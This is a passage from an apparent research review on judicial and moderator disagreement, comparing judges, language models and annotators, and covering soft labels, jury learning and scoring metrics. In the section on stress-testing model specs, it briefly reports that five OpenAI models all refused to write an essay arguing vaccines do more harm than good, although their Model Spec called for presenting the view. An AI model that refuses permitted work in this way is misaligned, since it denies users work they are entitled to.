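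|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

The judges affirmed 87% of convictions for the unsympathetic defendant and 41% for the sympathetic one. The precedent made almost no difference. The judges affirmed 61% of convictions when it favoured affirming and 64% when it favoured reversing. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

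In three cases the judge seems to have entered the wrong verdict, since the written reasons support affirming. Correcting these verdicts reduces the gap between the defendants from 45 points to 40. The precedent result is much less certain, because with so few judges the data are still compatible with a true effect of 30 points in the expected direction.

The judges wrote about the statute, the precedent and policy in their reasons. Only one mentioned the defendant's remorse, in passing, and that judge affirmed. The stated reasons, like the citations that models give, were a poor guide to what had influenced the verdicts.

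Spamann and colleagues then extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the Americans. They added a stronger precedent for reversal, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts. Judges affirmed six percentage points less often with this precedent than with the precedent for affirmance. With the original precedent for reversal, they affirmed five points less often than with the precedent for affirmance. The affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by nine points. None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the difference between the defendants was close (p = 0.06).

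The 45-point effect of sympathy shrank to nine points in the larger study, and was probably nearer five outside the United States. The researchers conclude that precedent has little effect, or at least not much more than sympathy does. Their interval is wide enough, though, that the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of precedent in this case, only a decisive one. If judges affirm 85% of convictions under the precedent for affirming, the upper end of the interval would allow them to affirm as few as 59% under the strongest precedent for reversing.

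### The same appeal with GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the original appeal to GPT-4o. The model's verdicts depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant. The American judges showed the opposite pattern, but in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report that 91 students at elite US law schools showed the same pattern as GPT-4o.

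Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Neither precedent in the original experiment was strong, and a judge could legitimately distinguish either, so the results don't establish that the model was better at following precedent. The precedent requiring specific direction mentioned that requirement only while defining another form of liability. The one rejecting it concerned an officer who had helped members of his own army and had been at the scene.

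Nine judges discussed the precedent that required specific direction, and seven of them declined to follow it, mostly because they considered it a passing remark or thought it came from a different context. That is ordinary legal reasoning, and it explains some of the judges' apparent indifference to precedent, but not why the defendant's character mattered.

A model that follows whichever precedent it receives may be giving weak authority too much weight. In the refund experiments, recorded outcomes similarly changed verdicts that a written policy was supposed to decide. A better test would give the model both weak and strong precedents, as Spamann and colleagues did with judges, and check whether it responds more to the strong ones. New material would also help, because GPT-4o's training data probably included the tribunal's real decisions and may have included the 2016 study.

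### Which state's law applies

In the second experiment, from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim over a car accident. The judges had 50 minutes and realistic materials.

Half of the judges sat in an imagined Wyoming court and half in an imagined South Dakota court. Wyoming uses a *rule*, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a *standard*, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute and so gives the judge more discretion. The researchers also varied the location of the accident, the parties' home state, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

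The effect of sympathy on judges' decisions was 45 points in one experiment and nine in its extension. In another experiment, with twice as many American judges as the first, there was no evidence that sympathy influenced the decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did. These results don't adequately support a general claim that judges follow their sympathies.

Posner and Saran repeated the accident case with GPT-5 in a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro made no errors either.

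The 52% measures how closely the judges followed the law, not how noisy their decisions were. Coin flips between the two possible answers would score about the same, but the judges weren't necessarily guessing. In a 2021 version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The experiment was designed so that each state's law would be correct about half the time, so if every judge had awarded full compensation regardless of the law, they would have scored about 50% while agreeing with each other completely.

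### Error or discretion?

On one view, these departures are mistakes. The two generals gave the same help to the same kind of force with the same knowledge, so one shouldn't go free because he is more likeable. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy a bias. The judges didn't mention sympathy, which supports this view, since a court that thought remorse relevant to guilt could have said so.

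Posner has questioned this view. In a 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. This argument is weak by itself, because students' lack of experience doesn't make everything they do differently from judges a fault.

A stronger argument is that the law sometimes leaves the decision open. *Silicon Formalism* defines an error as a departure from the law, but acknowledges that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further, arguing that applying legal terms always involves values. For example, a sign that bans vehicles from a park doesn't settle whether ambulances are allowed. A model that always gives the same answer is still making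 a choice that nobody authorized it to make.

Judges may also depart from a clear rule because its result is too harsh, which would explain the awards of full compensation. This justification is much harder to apply to the war crimes appeal, because a court can take a defendant's remorse into account in the sentence without changing the verdict.

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate error from discretion:

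| Evidence | Expected if departures are mistakes | Expected if they are deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the accident case | Judges wrongly apply the cap about as often as they wrongly refuse it | Nearly all departures avoid the cap |
| Rule or standard | Similar departure rates, or more where the law is harder to apply | More departures under a standard if judges are using discretion, and under either if they are correcting harsh results |
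| Both versions of the case side by side | Judges withdraw the difference in treatment | Judges keep it and defend it openly |
| A chance to reduce the sentence | Sympathy still affects the verdict | Sympathy affects the sentence instead |

The existing data are inconclusive. The judges in the accident case followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't significant. With about 30 judges in each group, it would have to reach roughly 25 points to be significant, and greater difficulty could also explain such a difference. Agreement among the judges who depart from the law wouldn't be enough either, because people can share a prejudice as easily as a sound judgment. The side-by-side comparison is probably the most useful, since it has judges justify the exact difference that the experiment detected.

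Even with perfect evidence about judges' motives, people would disagree about whether knowingly overriding a cap that a legislature enacted is justice or usurpation. Posner and Saran accept that whether the more law-abiding judge is the better one may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy.

### From two cases to a caseload

Adding more judges to the war crimes experiment would make its estimate for that appeal more precise but would reveal little about other appeals. Running a model more times on the same questions has the same limitation. A model that misapplied the law on 30% of legal questions would have about an even chance of getting two randomly chosen questions right (0.7² = 0.49), and could then repeat both correct answers on every run.

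The two cases also weren't chosen at random. Each isolates one legal question and gives the judge agreed facts, whereas ordinary cases often depend on which witness to believe. Neither tests whether lower courts obey higher ones, where precedent clearly matters. Spamann and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, which every US court has since respected, including those that had ruled the other way. The experiments are more relevant to new questions that no precedent directly addresses.

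Models look less uniform on other questions. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in a question's format could reverse a model's reading of a legal text. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. That gap is wider than the one between the two Miami judges. On the legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling*, however, different models agreed with each other much more than people did.

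Using one model for every case removes level noise, because there is only one judge, but the model's own severity then applies to everyone.

A refund team could measure how consistent its employees are by having five of them each decide the same 50 recent requests, chosen at random, and decide them again a month later with the names and order changed. Differences between the employees' averages would show the level noise, and changes in each employee's decisions between rounds would show the occasion noise. Most of the remaining disagreement would be pattern noise. The team could then run the model on the same requests, with the same precedents available, to see whether it varies less than the employees do.

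## Telling reasonable disagreement from error

Some differences between judges are reasonable, but a noise audit treats every difference as unwanted. Two moderators can read the same comment carefully, know the same rule and still disagree. A team needs to know what caused a split verdict before trying to get rid of it.

Suppose that a game's forum bans "threats and abuse", and someone comments on an update, "Whoever approved this patch should be shot." Three of five moderators remove the comment and two keep it. This could have happened for at least four reasons:

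- Someone was careless. A moderator in a hurry judged the insult in the comment above.
- Some moderators lacked a fact. The writer is the developer who approved the patch and was joking, but only two moderators recognised the name.
- The wording is unclear. Some moderators think that a threat must state an intention, and others count any violent wish. (The comment itself could also be unclear, for instance if it might be a quotation from the game.)
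- The moderators have different values or experience. They all see an exaggeration, and the rule leaves exaggerations to their judgment. One has received death threats and finds the remark intolerable, while another thinks angry players should be free to vent.

Five tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | Carelessness | Missing fact | Unclear wording | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | Verdicts change, even on easy cases | Verdicts change if people were guessing | Verdicts change if people waver between readings | Verdicts mostly stay the same |
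| Add the missing fact | Little change | The split shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Clarify the rule | Little change | Little change | The split shrinks | Verdicts may converge, but the objections remain |
| Let people discuss the case | Someone points out the slip | Helps if someone knows the fact | The group discovers its two readings | People understand each other but still differ |
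| Compare groups | No pattern | Follows who knows the fact | Follows team or training | May follow background or outlook |

Clarifying the rule is the hardest test to interpret. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) points out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. If the forum announces that violent wishes count as threats, all five moderators may remove the comment, including the one who thinks the new rule is too strict. So it helps to ask moderators both how they would apply the rule and whether they agree with it.

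### Adding facts and clarifying rules

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to match the remedy to the source. Crowd workers rated the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and the similarity of 50 pairs of words. Each worker marked the whole range of ratings they would accept. The average width of the ranges measures *ambiguity*, meaning how unsure individuals are. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, with a correction because wide ranges overlap more by chance:

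disagreement between two workers = overlap expected by chance − actual overlap

Suppose that two workers are fairly sure of their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 but disagree. One accepts ratings from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other accepts 0.7 to 0.9. Each range covers a fifth of the scale, so the expected overlap is 20%, the actual overlap is zero, and disagreement is 0.2. If both workers are instead unsure and accept 0.2 to 0.8, they don't disagree. The expected overlap is then 60%, the actual overlap is 100%, and disagreement is −0.4.

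New workers then rated the same items. Some also saw more context, such as the comment that the test comment replied to. Others saw guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic," that a separate group had written after discussing disputed items.

| Remedy | Measured on | Comments | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Ambiguity, in the most ambiguous tenth of items | −25.7% | −21.4% |
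| New guidelines | Disagreement, in the most disputed tenth of items | −11.2% | −22.2% |

Each tenth contains only five items, and extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. But that would have lowered scores equally under both remedies, and only the matching remedy lowered them significantly. Adding context to every item seemed to raise disagreement slightly, perhaps because people who learn more can become surer of opposite verdicts. Applying the matching remedy only to the worst items lowered the overall averages of both measures, but not significantly.

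The workers who used the new guidelines had not taken part in the discussions, so the experiment tested clearer rules, not whether discussion changes minds. Majumdar and colleagues offer some evidence on discussion. Their two annotators disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen Bluesky posts, and talking resolved 21 of these and improved the guidelines. A third annotator settled the other ten, which gave each post a label but didn't explain why the first two disagreed. Even with the improved guidelines, the two annotators disagreed on 283 posts in harder sets, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. Agreement after a discussion can also mean that one person gave in. Collecting a private verdict from each person afterwards would help detect this.

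Clearer rules can greatly increase agreement between coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded 100 texts for whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. After they added clearer definitions, exclusions and guidance for mixed cases, their chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The three coders had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, which may explain part of the gain. But most of the recent language models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more with the humans under the new rules.

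It is harder to show that the rules are now clear enough. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers refined their guidelines on about 50 pilot samples before five annotators labelled each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time. The paper cites this as evidence that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of disagreement. But a rule with two plausible readings would produce three-to-two splits, not five different answers. Even five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time.

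### Comparing groups of raters

Much research on value differences compares demographic groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's in 34% of conversations, mostly because the expert saw a danger that the majority didn't.

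In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe. They suggest, plausibly, that the history of racial violence explains the gap. But with groups this small, a gap this large would occur by chance in a few percent of conversations, and they chose this one as an illustration. Their statistical model of the full data is better evidence, and they also used it to show that race, gender and age affected ratings in combination.

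Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. To address this problem, Oesterling and colleagues found simple rules that reproduced each rater's labels and compared them with rules that reproduced the expert's. Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user was offensive, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. The task was to judge only the reply, so Oesterling and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly address.

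Labels alone can't prove a misunderstanding, though. A rater might understand the task perfectly and still think that a friendly reply to a racist is unsafe. Asking raters which part of the conversation they judged would help settle this.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater with a probability of 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest group compared with the oldest. These differences are statistically significant but small, so most of the disagreement must be between people in the same group. (Overall agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers favoured images on which earlier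 raters had split.)

Disagreement can reflect a difference in values even when it doesn't follow demographic lines. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people's social media use and opinions about online toxicity helped predict how they labelled hate speech, while gender and education did not. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot's responses were appropriate differed by clinical framework rather than by demographic group.

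Grouping people by their reasons is riskier. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports that grouping people by inferred values removed nearly all the disagreement in some datasets. But one of its methods infers the groups from the rationales for the labels, and people who give the same rationale will usually give the same label.

Moderators can also split along demographic lines because some of them lack a fact. If only some know that a word is a slur, the split may follow age or nationality even though everyone wants to remove slurs. The team can explain the word to everyone and see whether the disagreement goes away.

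### Asking the same person again

Few researchers ask annotators to judge the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing so.

The results need comparing with the disagreement between people. If one moderator removes a certain comment with probability p and another with probability q, and every verdict is independent, then:

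disagreement between the two − average disagreement of each with themselves = (p − q)²

Suppose the two moderators disagree with each other 30% of the time and with themselves 10% of the time. The difference is 0.20, so their chances of removing the comment are about 45 percentage points apart. If they disagreed only because each was inconsistent, the difference would be zero. The difference measures how much of their disagreement is stable, but a moderator who consistently misreads the task will look as stable as one with firm values.

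Experts can also change their verdicts for reasons other than carelessness. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts saw 111 sentences twice and put them in the same category 71% to 90% of the time. Their changes were concentrated in complex cases, whereas careless experts would have changed their answers on easy ones too. A repeat test should therefore include some cases with obvious answers.

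People can also learn between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own old scores (0.58 and 0.42). The annotators had either become more careful or come to interpret the task in the same way, because fixed differences in values can't explain these correlations.

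*EVADE* (2025) describes another check, in which annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations support those labels. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake.

Outright error may cause only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research on two datasets in which people chose between chatbot responses. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that other causes included personal taste and different views on length, format and when a chatbot should refuse.

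### When models disagree

Running several models is cheaper than recruiting several people, and models often split on the same cases as people do. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models on 14 coding tasks. They measured disagreement between the models with the same formula as the flip rate, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that gave a text one of the two labels. In the tasks where humans agreed best, this disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that divided them. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce about the second figure.

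*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* links disagreement among models to unclear rules. Three models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models followed the company's Model Spec. All five responses were judged to break it in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five very different responses all seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one type of conflict, for example, refusing a request broke the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it broke a safety principle.

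The three judges also disagreed with each other, often because they read the Spec differently. One response gave a parent a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because omitting established science conflicts with factual accuracy. A sentence in the Spec about omissions could resolve this.

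But at least one response passed in more than 90% of the high-disagreement scenarios, so a split between models is a reason to examine the rule, not proof that it is faulty. Similarly, *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses disagreement among humans to decide which cases need review, but not as a label for ambiguity or different values. Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is clear either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec they should have presented views from across the spectrum of opinion.

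### Right answers and reasonable people

Suppose the moderators have all the facts, understand the rule and each reach the same verdict again a month later, but still disagree with each other. Philosophers differ on whether one side must be wrong.

Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he describes a judge who looks for interpretations that fit the past decisions well enough, then chooses the one that makes the best moral sense of them. Caputo mentions one of Dworkin's examples, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which several interpretations fit well enough. A woman suffered psychiatric injury when she saw her injured family in hospital after a road accident, whereas earlier successful claimants had been at or near the scene. The judge has to decide which principle best justifies those earlier awards and whether it covers her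 too. Dworkin thought such a question could have a right answer even when it was difficult enough for careful judges to disagree.

On this view, at least one side of a split is mistaken, and only argument can show which. Averaging the verdicts is the wrong response because the majority may be wrong. But Dworkin had in mind mature legal systems with a great many decisions and principles to draw on. A forum with one vague rule and 30 past removals may not have enough material to determine an answer. H. L. A. Hart, whom Caputo also discusses, thought courts must balance competing interests when rules and precedents don't settle a case. If he was right, the moderators may have been free to reach either verdict on the patch comment.

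In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls used the term *burdens of judgment* for the causes of lasting disagreement among sincere, well-informed people. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, and people who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases. People's life experience shapes how they assess evidence and values, as with the moderator who had received death threats. A lasting split is therefore a normal result of free people using their reason, and isn't in itself a sign of carelessness or bad faith.

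Reasonable people, in Rawls's sense, are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them. He did not conclude that every view is reasonable or that opposing views are equally true. He was writing about how citizens with different religions and moral outlooks can share political institutions, so applying his account to moderation extends it. It would mean treating the split as a question of fair procedure, such as who should decide and whether the losing side could accept the method.

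Cass Sunstein pointed out that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons, which he called an *incompletely theorized agreement*. One moderator might remove the patch comment to protect the developers, and another because hostile threads drive away new players. Their different reasons aren't a flaw in the verdict, and a team that insisted on a shared theory might never decide anything. But if the next comment wishes death on a fictional character, the first reason no longer applies and the two moderators may disagree. A unanimous precedent can therefore give less guidance than it seems to. Conversely, people can accept an abstract rule against abuse but disagree about what counts as abuse.

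### Prejudice and poor work

One objection is that calling disagreement reasonable can protect people who don't deserve it. A bigot could describe contempt for a minority as a different perspective, and a worker who clicks at random could defend random labels the same way.

Fleisig and colleagues reply that people often confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but may not be prejudiced. That rater may belong to the community that a comment attacks and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

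To catch poor work, they recommend checks that don't penalise minority opinions, such as qualification tests and asking the same person again. They also mention control items on which no careful person could disagree. Homan and colleagues used a riskier procedure, which treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with others as one sign of an unreliable rater. They inspected each suspected rater's answers before removing anyone, but sincere dissenters were still more likely to be suspected.

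Fleisig and colleagues also want researchers to state how much disagreement is acceptable. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". A forum can likewise declare that removing insults based on ethnicity is not open to disagreement, so a moderator who keeps one has made an error under that rule.

These replies deal with poor work better than with prejudice. A prejudiced moderator can be attentive, well informed, consistent and typical of a large group, and would then get the same results on all five tests as someone with a reasonable difference in values. A paired test can expose some of them. If a moderator removes an insult about Germans but keeps the same insult about Roma, they are breaking their own standard unless they can name a relevant difference. A moderator who would keep both insults still passes, so the forum has to decide which values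 it will accept from its moderators.

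## Recording and scoring divided judgments

Moderators sometimes still disagree after a forum has dealt with carelessness, missing facts and unclear rules. Suppose ten moderators judge a comment calling a game's developers "clowns who despise their own players". Six would keep it and four would remove it, and a month later the split is much the same. The forum has to decide what to store in its case base and what to do when someone posts the same comment again.

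### What the case base can store

| Record | Content for this comment | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Keep | How close the vote was |
| Distribution | 60% keep, 40% remove | Who disagreed, and why |
| Verdicts by group | Players: 5 of 6 keep. Developers: 1 of 4 keep | The reasons, and any division that cuts across the chosen groups |
| Verdicts with reasons and dissents | Keep, as harsh criticism. Four dissent because of the name-calling | Very little, but it takes longer to write and is harder to score |

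The usual choice is to record the majority verdict, but this gives the comment the same label as one that all ten moderators would keep. It can also make the case base inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that different people often judge different items, so one majority may find a phrase offensive while another accepts it in a different sentence. Suppose that 60% of all moderators would keep our comment, and that three moderators chosen at random vote on each copy of it. The majority will favour keeping it about 65% of the time, so two identical copies will get opposite labels 46% of the time. Panels of 101 moderators would cut that to about 4%, but no forum will convene panels that large for every comment.

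Researchers call a recorded distribution a *soft label*. All the votes belong in a single record, because ten separate precedents would contradict each other.

A soft label shows how many people disagreed but not who they were. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that designers usually need to know who disagrees and why. In our example, three of the four votes for removal come from developers, whom the comment attacks. But there are only four developers, so one changed vote would move the share of developers favoring removal by 25 percentage points.

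Reasons, unlike votes alone, help to show how far a ruling extends, as in Horty's reason model. If the dissenters objected to the name-calling, they would probably also remove "idiots who despise their own players" but keep "developers who despise their own players".

### Scoring a predicted split

Suppose that one system gives "keep" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60. Both favour the majority verdict, so they are equally accurate by the usual measure. *Cross-entropy* instead compares the predicted probabilities with the recorded shares, using natural logarithms:

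cross-entropy = −(share who keep × ln P(keep) + share who remove × ln P(remove))

first system: −(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.85

second system: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) ≈ 0.67

Lower scores are better. Nearly all of the first system's score comes from the four votes for removal, which it gave a probability of only 1%.

The second system predicted the split perfectly but didn't score zero, because 0.67 is the lowest possible cross-entropy for a 60 to 40 split. This makes scores hard to compare across comments. The *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the gaps between predicted and recorded shares, is zero for every perfect prediction:

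Manhattan distance = |share who keep − P(keep)| + |share who remove − P(remove)|

| Predicted probability of "keep" | Moderators who keep | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

By cross-entropy, the last prediction looks like the best of the three, although it is 30 points off.

The recorded share is only an estimate, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against treating every observed percentage as exact. If six of ten moderators vote to keep the comment, that result is compatible with anywhere from about 31% to 83% of all moderators wanting to keep it. Even if the true share were 60% and a system predicted exactly that, the average Manhattan distance between its prediction and the vote shares of random ten-person panels would be 0.24.

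### From soft labels to simulated juries

Interest in training on disagreement grew well before 2025. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that researchers should consider disagreement when they test a model as well as when they train it.

The simplest method is to train on soft labels. In ordinary training, the label for our comment is "keep" and the penalty is −ln P(keep), which is smallest when the model gives "keep" a probability of 1. Training therefore makes the model overconfident, like the overconfident system in the example. With soft labels, the penalty is the cross-entropy above, which is smallest when that probability is 0.60. Including the comment ten times in the training data, once with each moderator's verdict, has the same effect on average.

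Other methods model each annotator separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three designs: a separate model for each annotator, a single model with one output per annotator, and a model that shares the layers that process the text but gives each annotator their own final layer. Most annotators label only some of the items, so training skips the missing labels. On seven classification tasks, the third design did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its predicted labels also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of uncertainty did. The model predicts every annotator's label for each new post, so the verdict doesn't depend on which annotators were available.

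Jury learning lets the operator choose whose judgments count:

1. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to.
2. The operator fills the seats of a jury, for example with six players and six developers.
3. The software draws many juries that fit this description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. Each jury votes or averages its ratings, and the median result becomes the verdict.

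Drawing many juries makes the verdict more stable. If 60% of people would keep a comment, a single random jury of twelve favours removal 16% of the time and ties another 18% of the time. The median over hundreds of juries will almost always be "keep".

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on toxicity ratings from 17,280 people and asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries changed 14% of the system's classifications. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since what counts as better depends on whose judgment one accepts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so the prediction for a simulated juror may depend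 heavily on the average ratings of the groups that juror belongs to.

A different use of disagreement is to correct a system's reported accuracy. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, first estimate how often a label differs from the one that the same annotator would give most often. If annotators contradict themselves at rate r when they judge an item twice, then:

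flip probability = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

For a choice between two labels, the next step removes this noise from the recorded shares:

corrected share = (recorded share − flip probability) ÷ (1 − 2 × flip probability)

The final step scores the system's verdict against the corrected shares. Suppose our moderators contradict themselves 18% of the time. The flip probability is then 10%, and the corrected share for keeping the comment is 62.5%. The split therefore mostly reflects real disagreement, and no single verdict can match the settled view of more than 62.5% of the moderators.

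With the same flip probability, a split of nine to one becomes unanimous, which is a mistake if the dissenter was sincere. The researchers reduce this risk by estimating separate flip probabilities for items with different levels of disagreement. On a popular toxicity detection test, systems had reached a discrimination score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. After the correction, even an ideal system that always predicted the majority label could reach only 0.73.

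### Results since 2025

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted how annotators would split, and many also predicted each annotator's label. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance or, for graded ratings, the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far off a prediction is on the scale. The baseline always gave the most common answer in the training data. Lower scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row because the measures differ between datasets.

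| Dataset | Annotators | Split: best system | Split: baseline | Individual labels: best system | Individual labels: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The best system misjudged the share of annotators who saw irony by about 21 points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of that error was unavoidable, because only about five people judged each reply. If the wider population divides 60 to 40, even a perfect prediction of that split will differ from the share in a random panel of five by about 17 points on average. Predictions of individual annotators' irony judgments were only slightly better than the baseline, with errors on 28.9% of labels instead of 31.6%.

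The systems did much better when the same four people had judged every item. Those people had also explained their labels, and the leading systems used the explanations, which a forum wouldn't have for a new comment. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a newly hired moderator's judgments.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, which put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. These examples produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. The system in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach and came second. In effect, both systems used each annotator's past decisions as personal precedents and then combined the predicted verdicts into a soft label. Some smaller models did benefit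 from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports good results from a compromise in which clusters of people who tend to agree are modeled, rather than each individual.

A soft label can still misrepresent what people think if they had to choose a single answer. Suppose that half of a group would accept only "keep", 20% would accept only "remove", and 30% find both reasonable. The same opinions would be recorded as 80% "keep" if that last 30% all chose "keep", and as 50% "keep" if they all chose "remove".

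Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this can lead a team to choose the wrong model as a judge. People and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently, which looks like disagreement even if both find the same answers acceptable. In a test with five commercial models rating toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed several acceptable ratings. A forum could avoid the problem by asking moderators to mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

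Language models also tend to understate disagreement. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that models often put most of their probability on one answer when people were divided. In one example, the most popular answer had 30% support, but a directly prompted model concentrated its probability on a single option. Averaging the model's answers from several demographic perspectives reduced the distance between its distribution and the real one from 0.169 to 0.019, where zero is a perfect match.

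Wagner and Abend (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Express Your Doubts*. To be right as often as possible, a model should put all its probability on the most likely answer, so its probabilities needn't match how often each answer occurs. They recommend having the model state the probabilities in its answer. For our comment, that means asking the model what share of moderators would keep it, rather than whether to keep it.

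Running a model repeatedly is not a substitute for asking it how people would split, because the variation between runs may have nothing to do with disagreement among people. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five of a model's ratings differed from its most frequent rating of the same response.

### Why matching the split conflicts with consistency

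Suppose a system keeps our comment with probability 0.6 and removes it otherwise. Over many copies, the proportions of its verdicts would match the soft label. But the flip rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, so two people who posted the same comment would get different verdicts 48% of the time.

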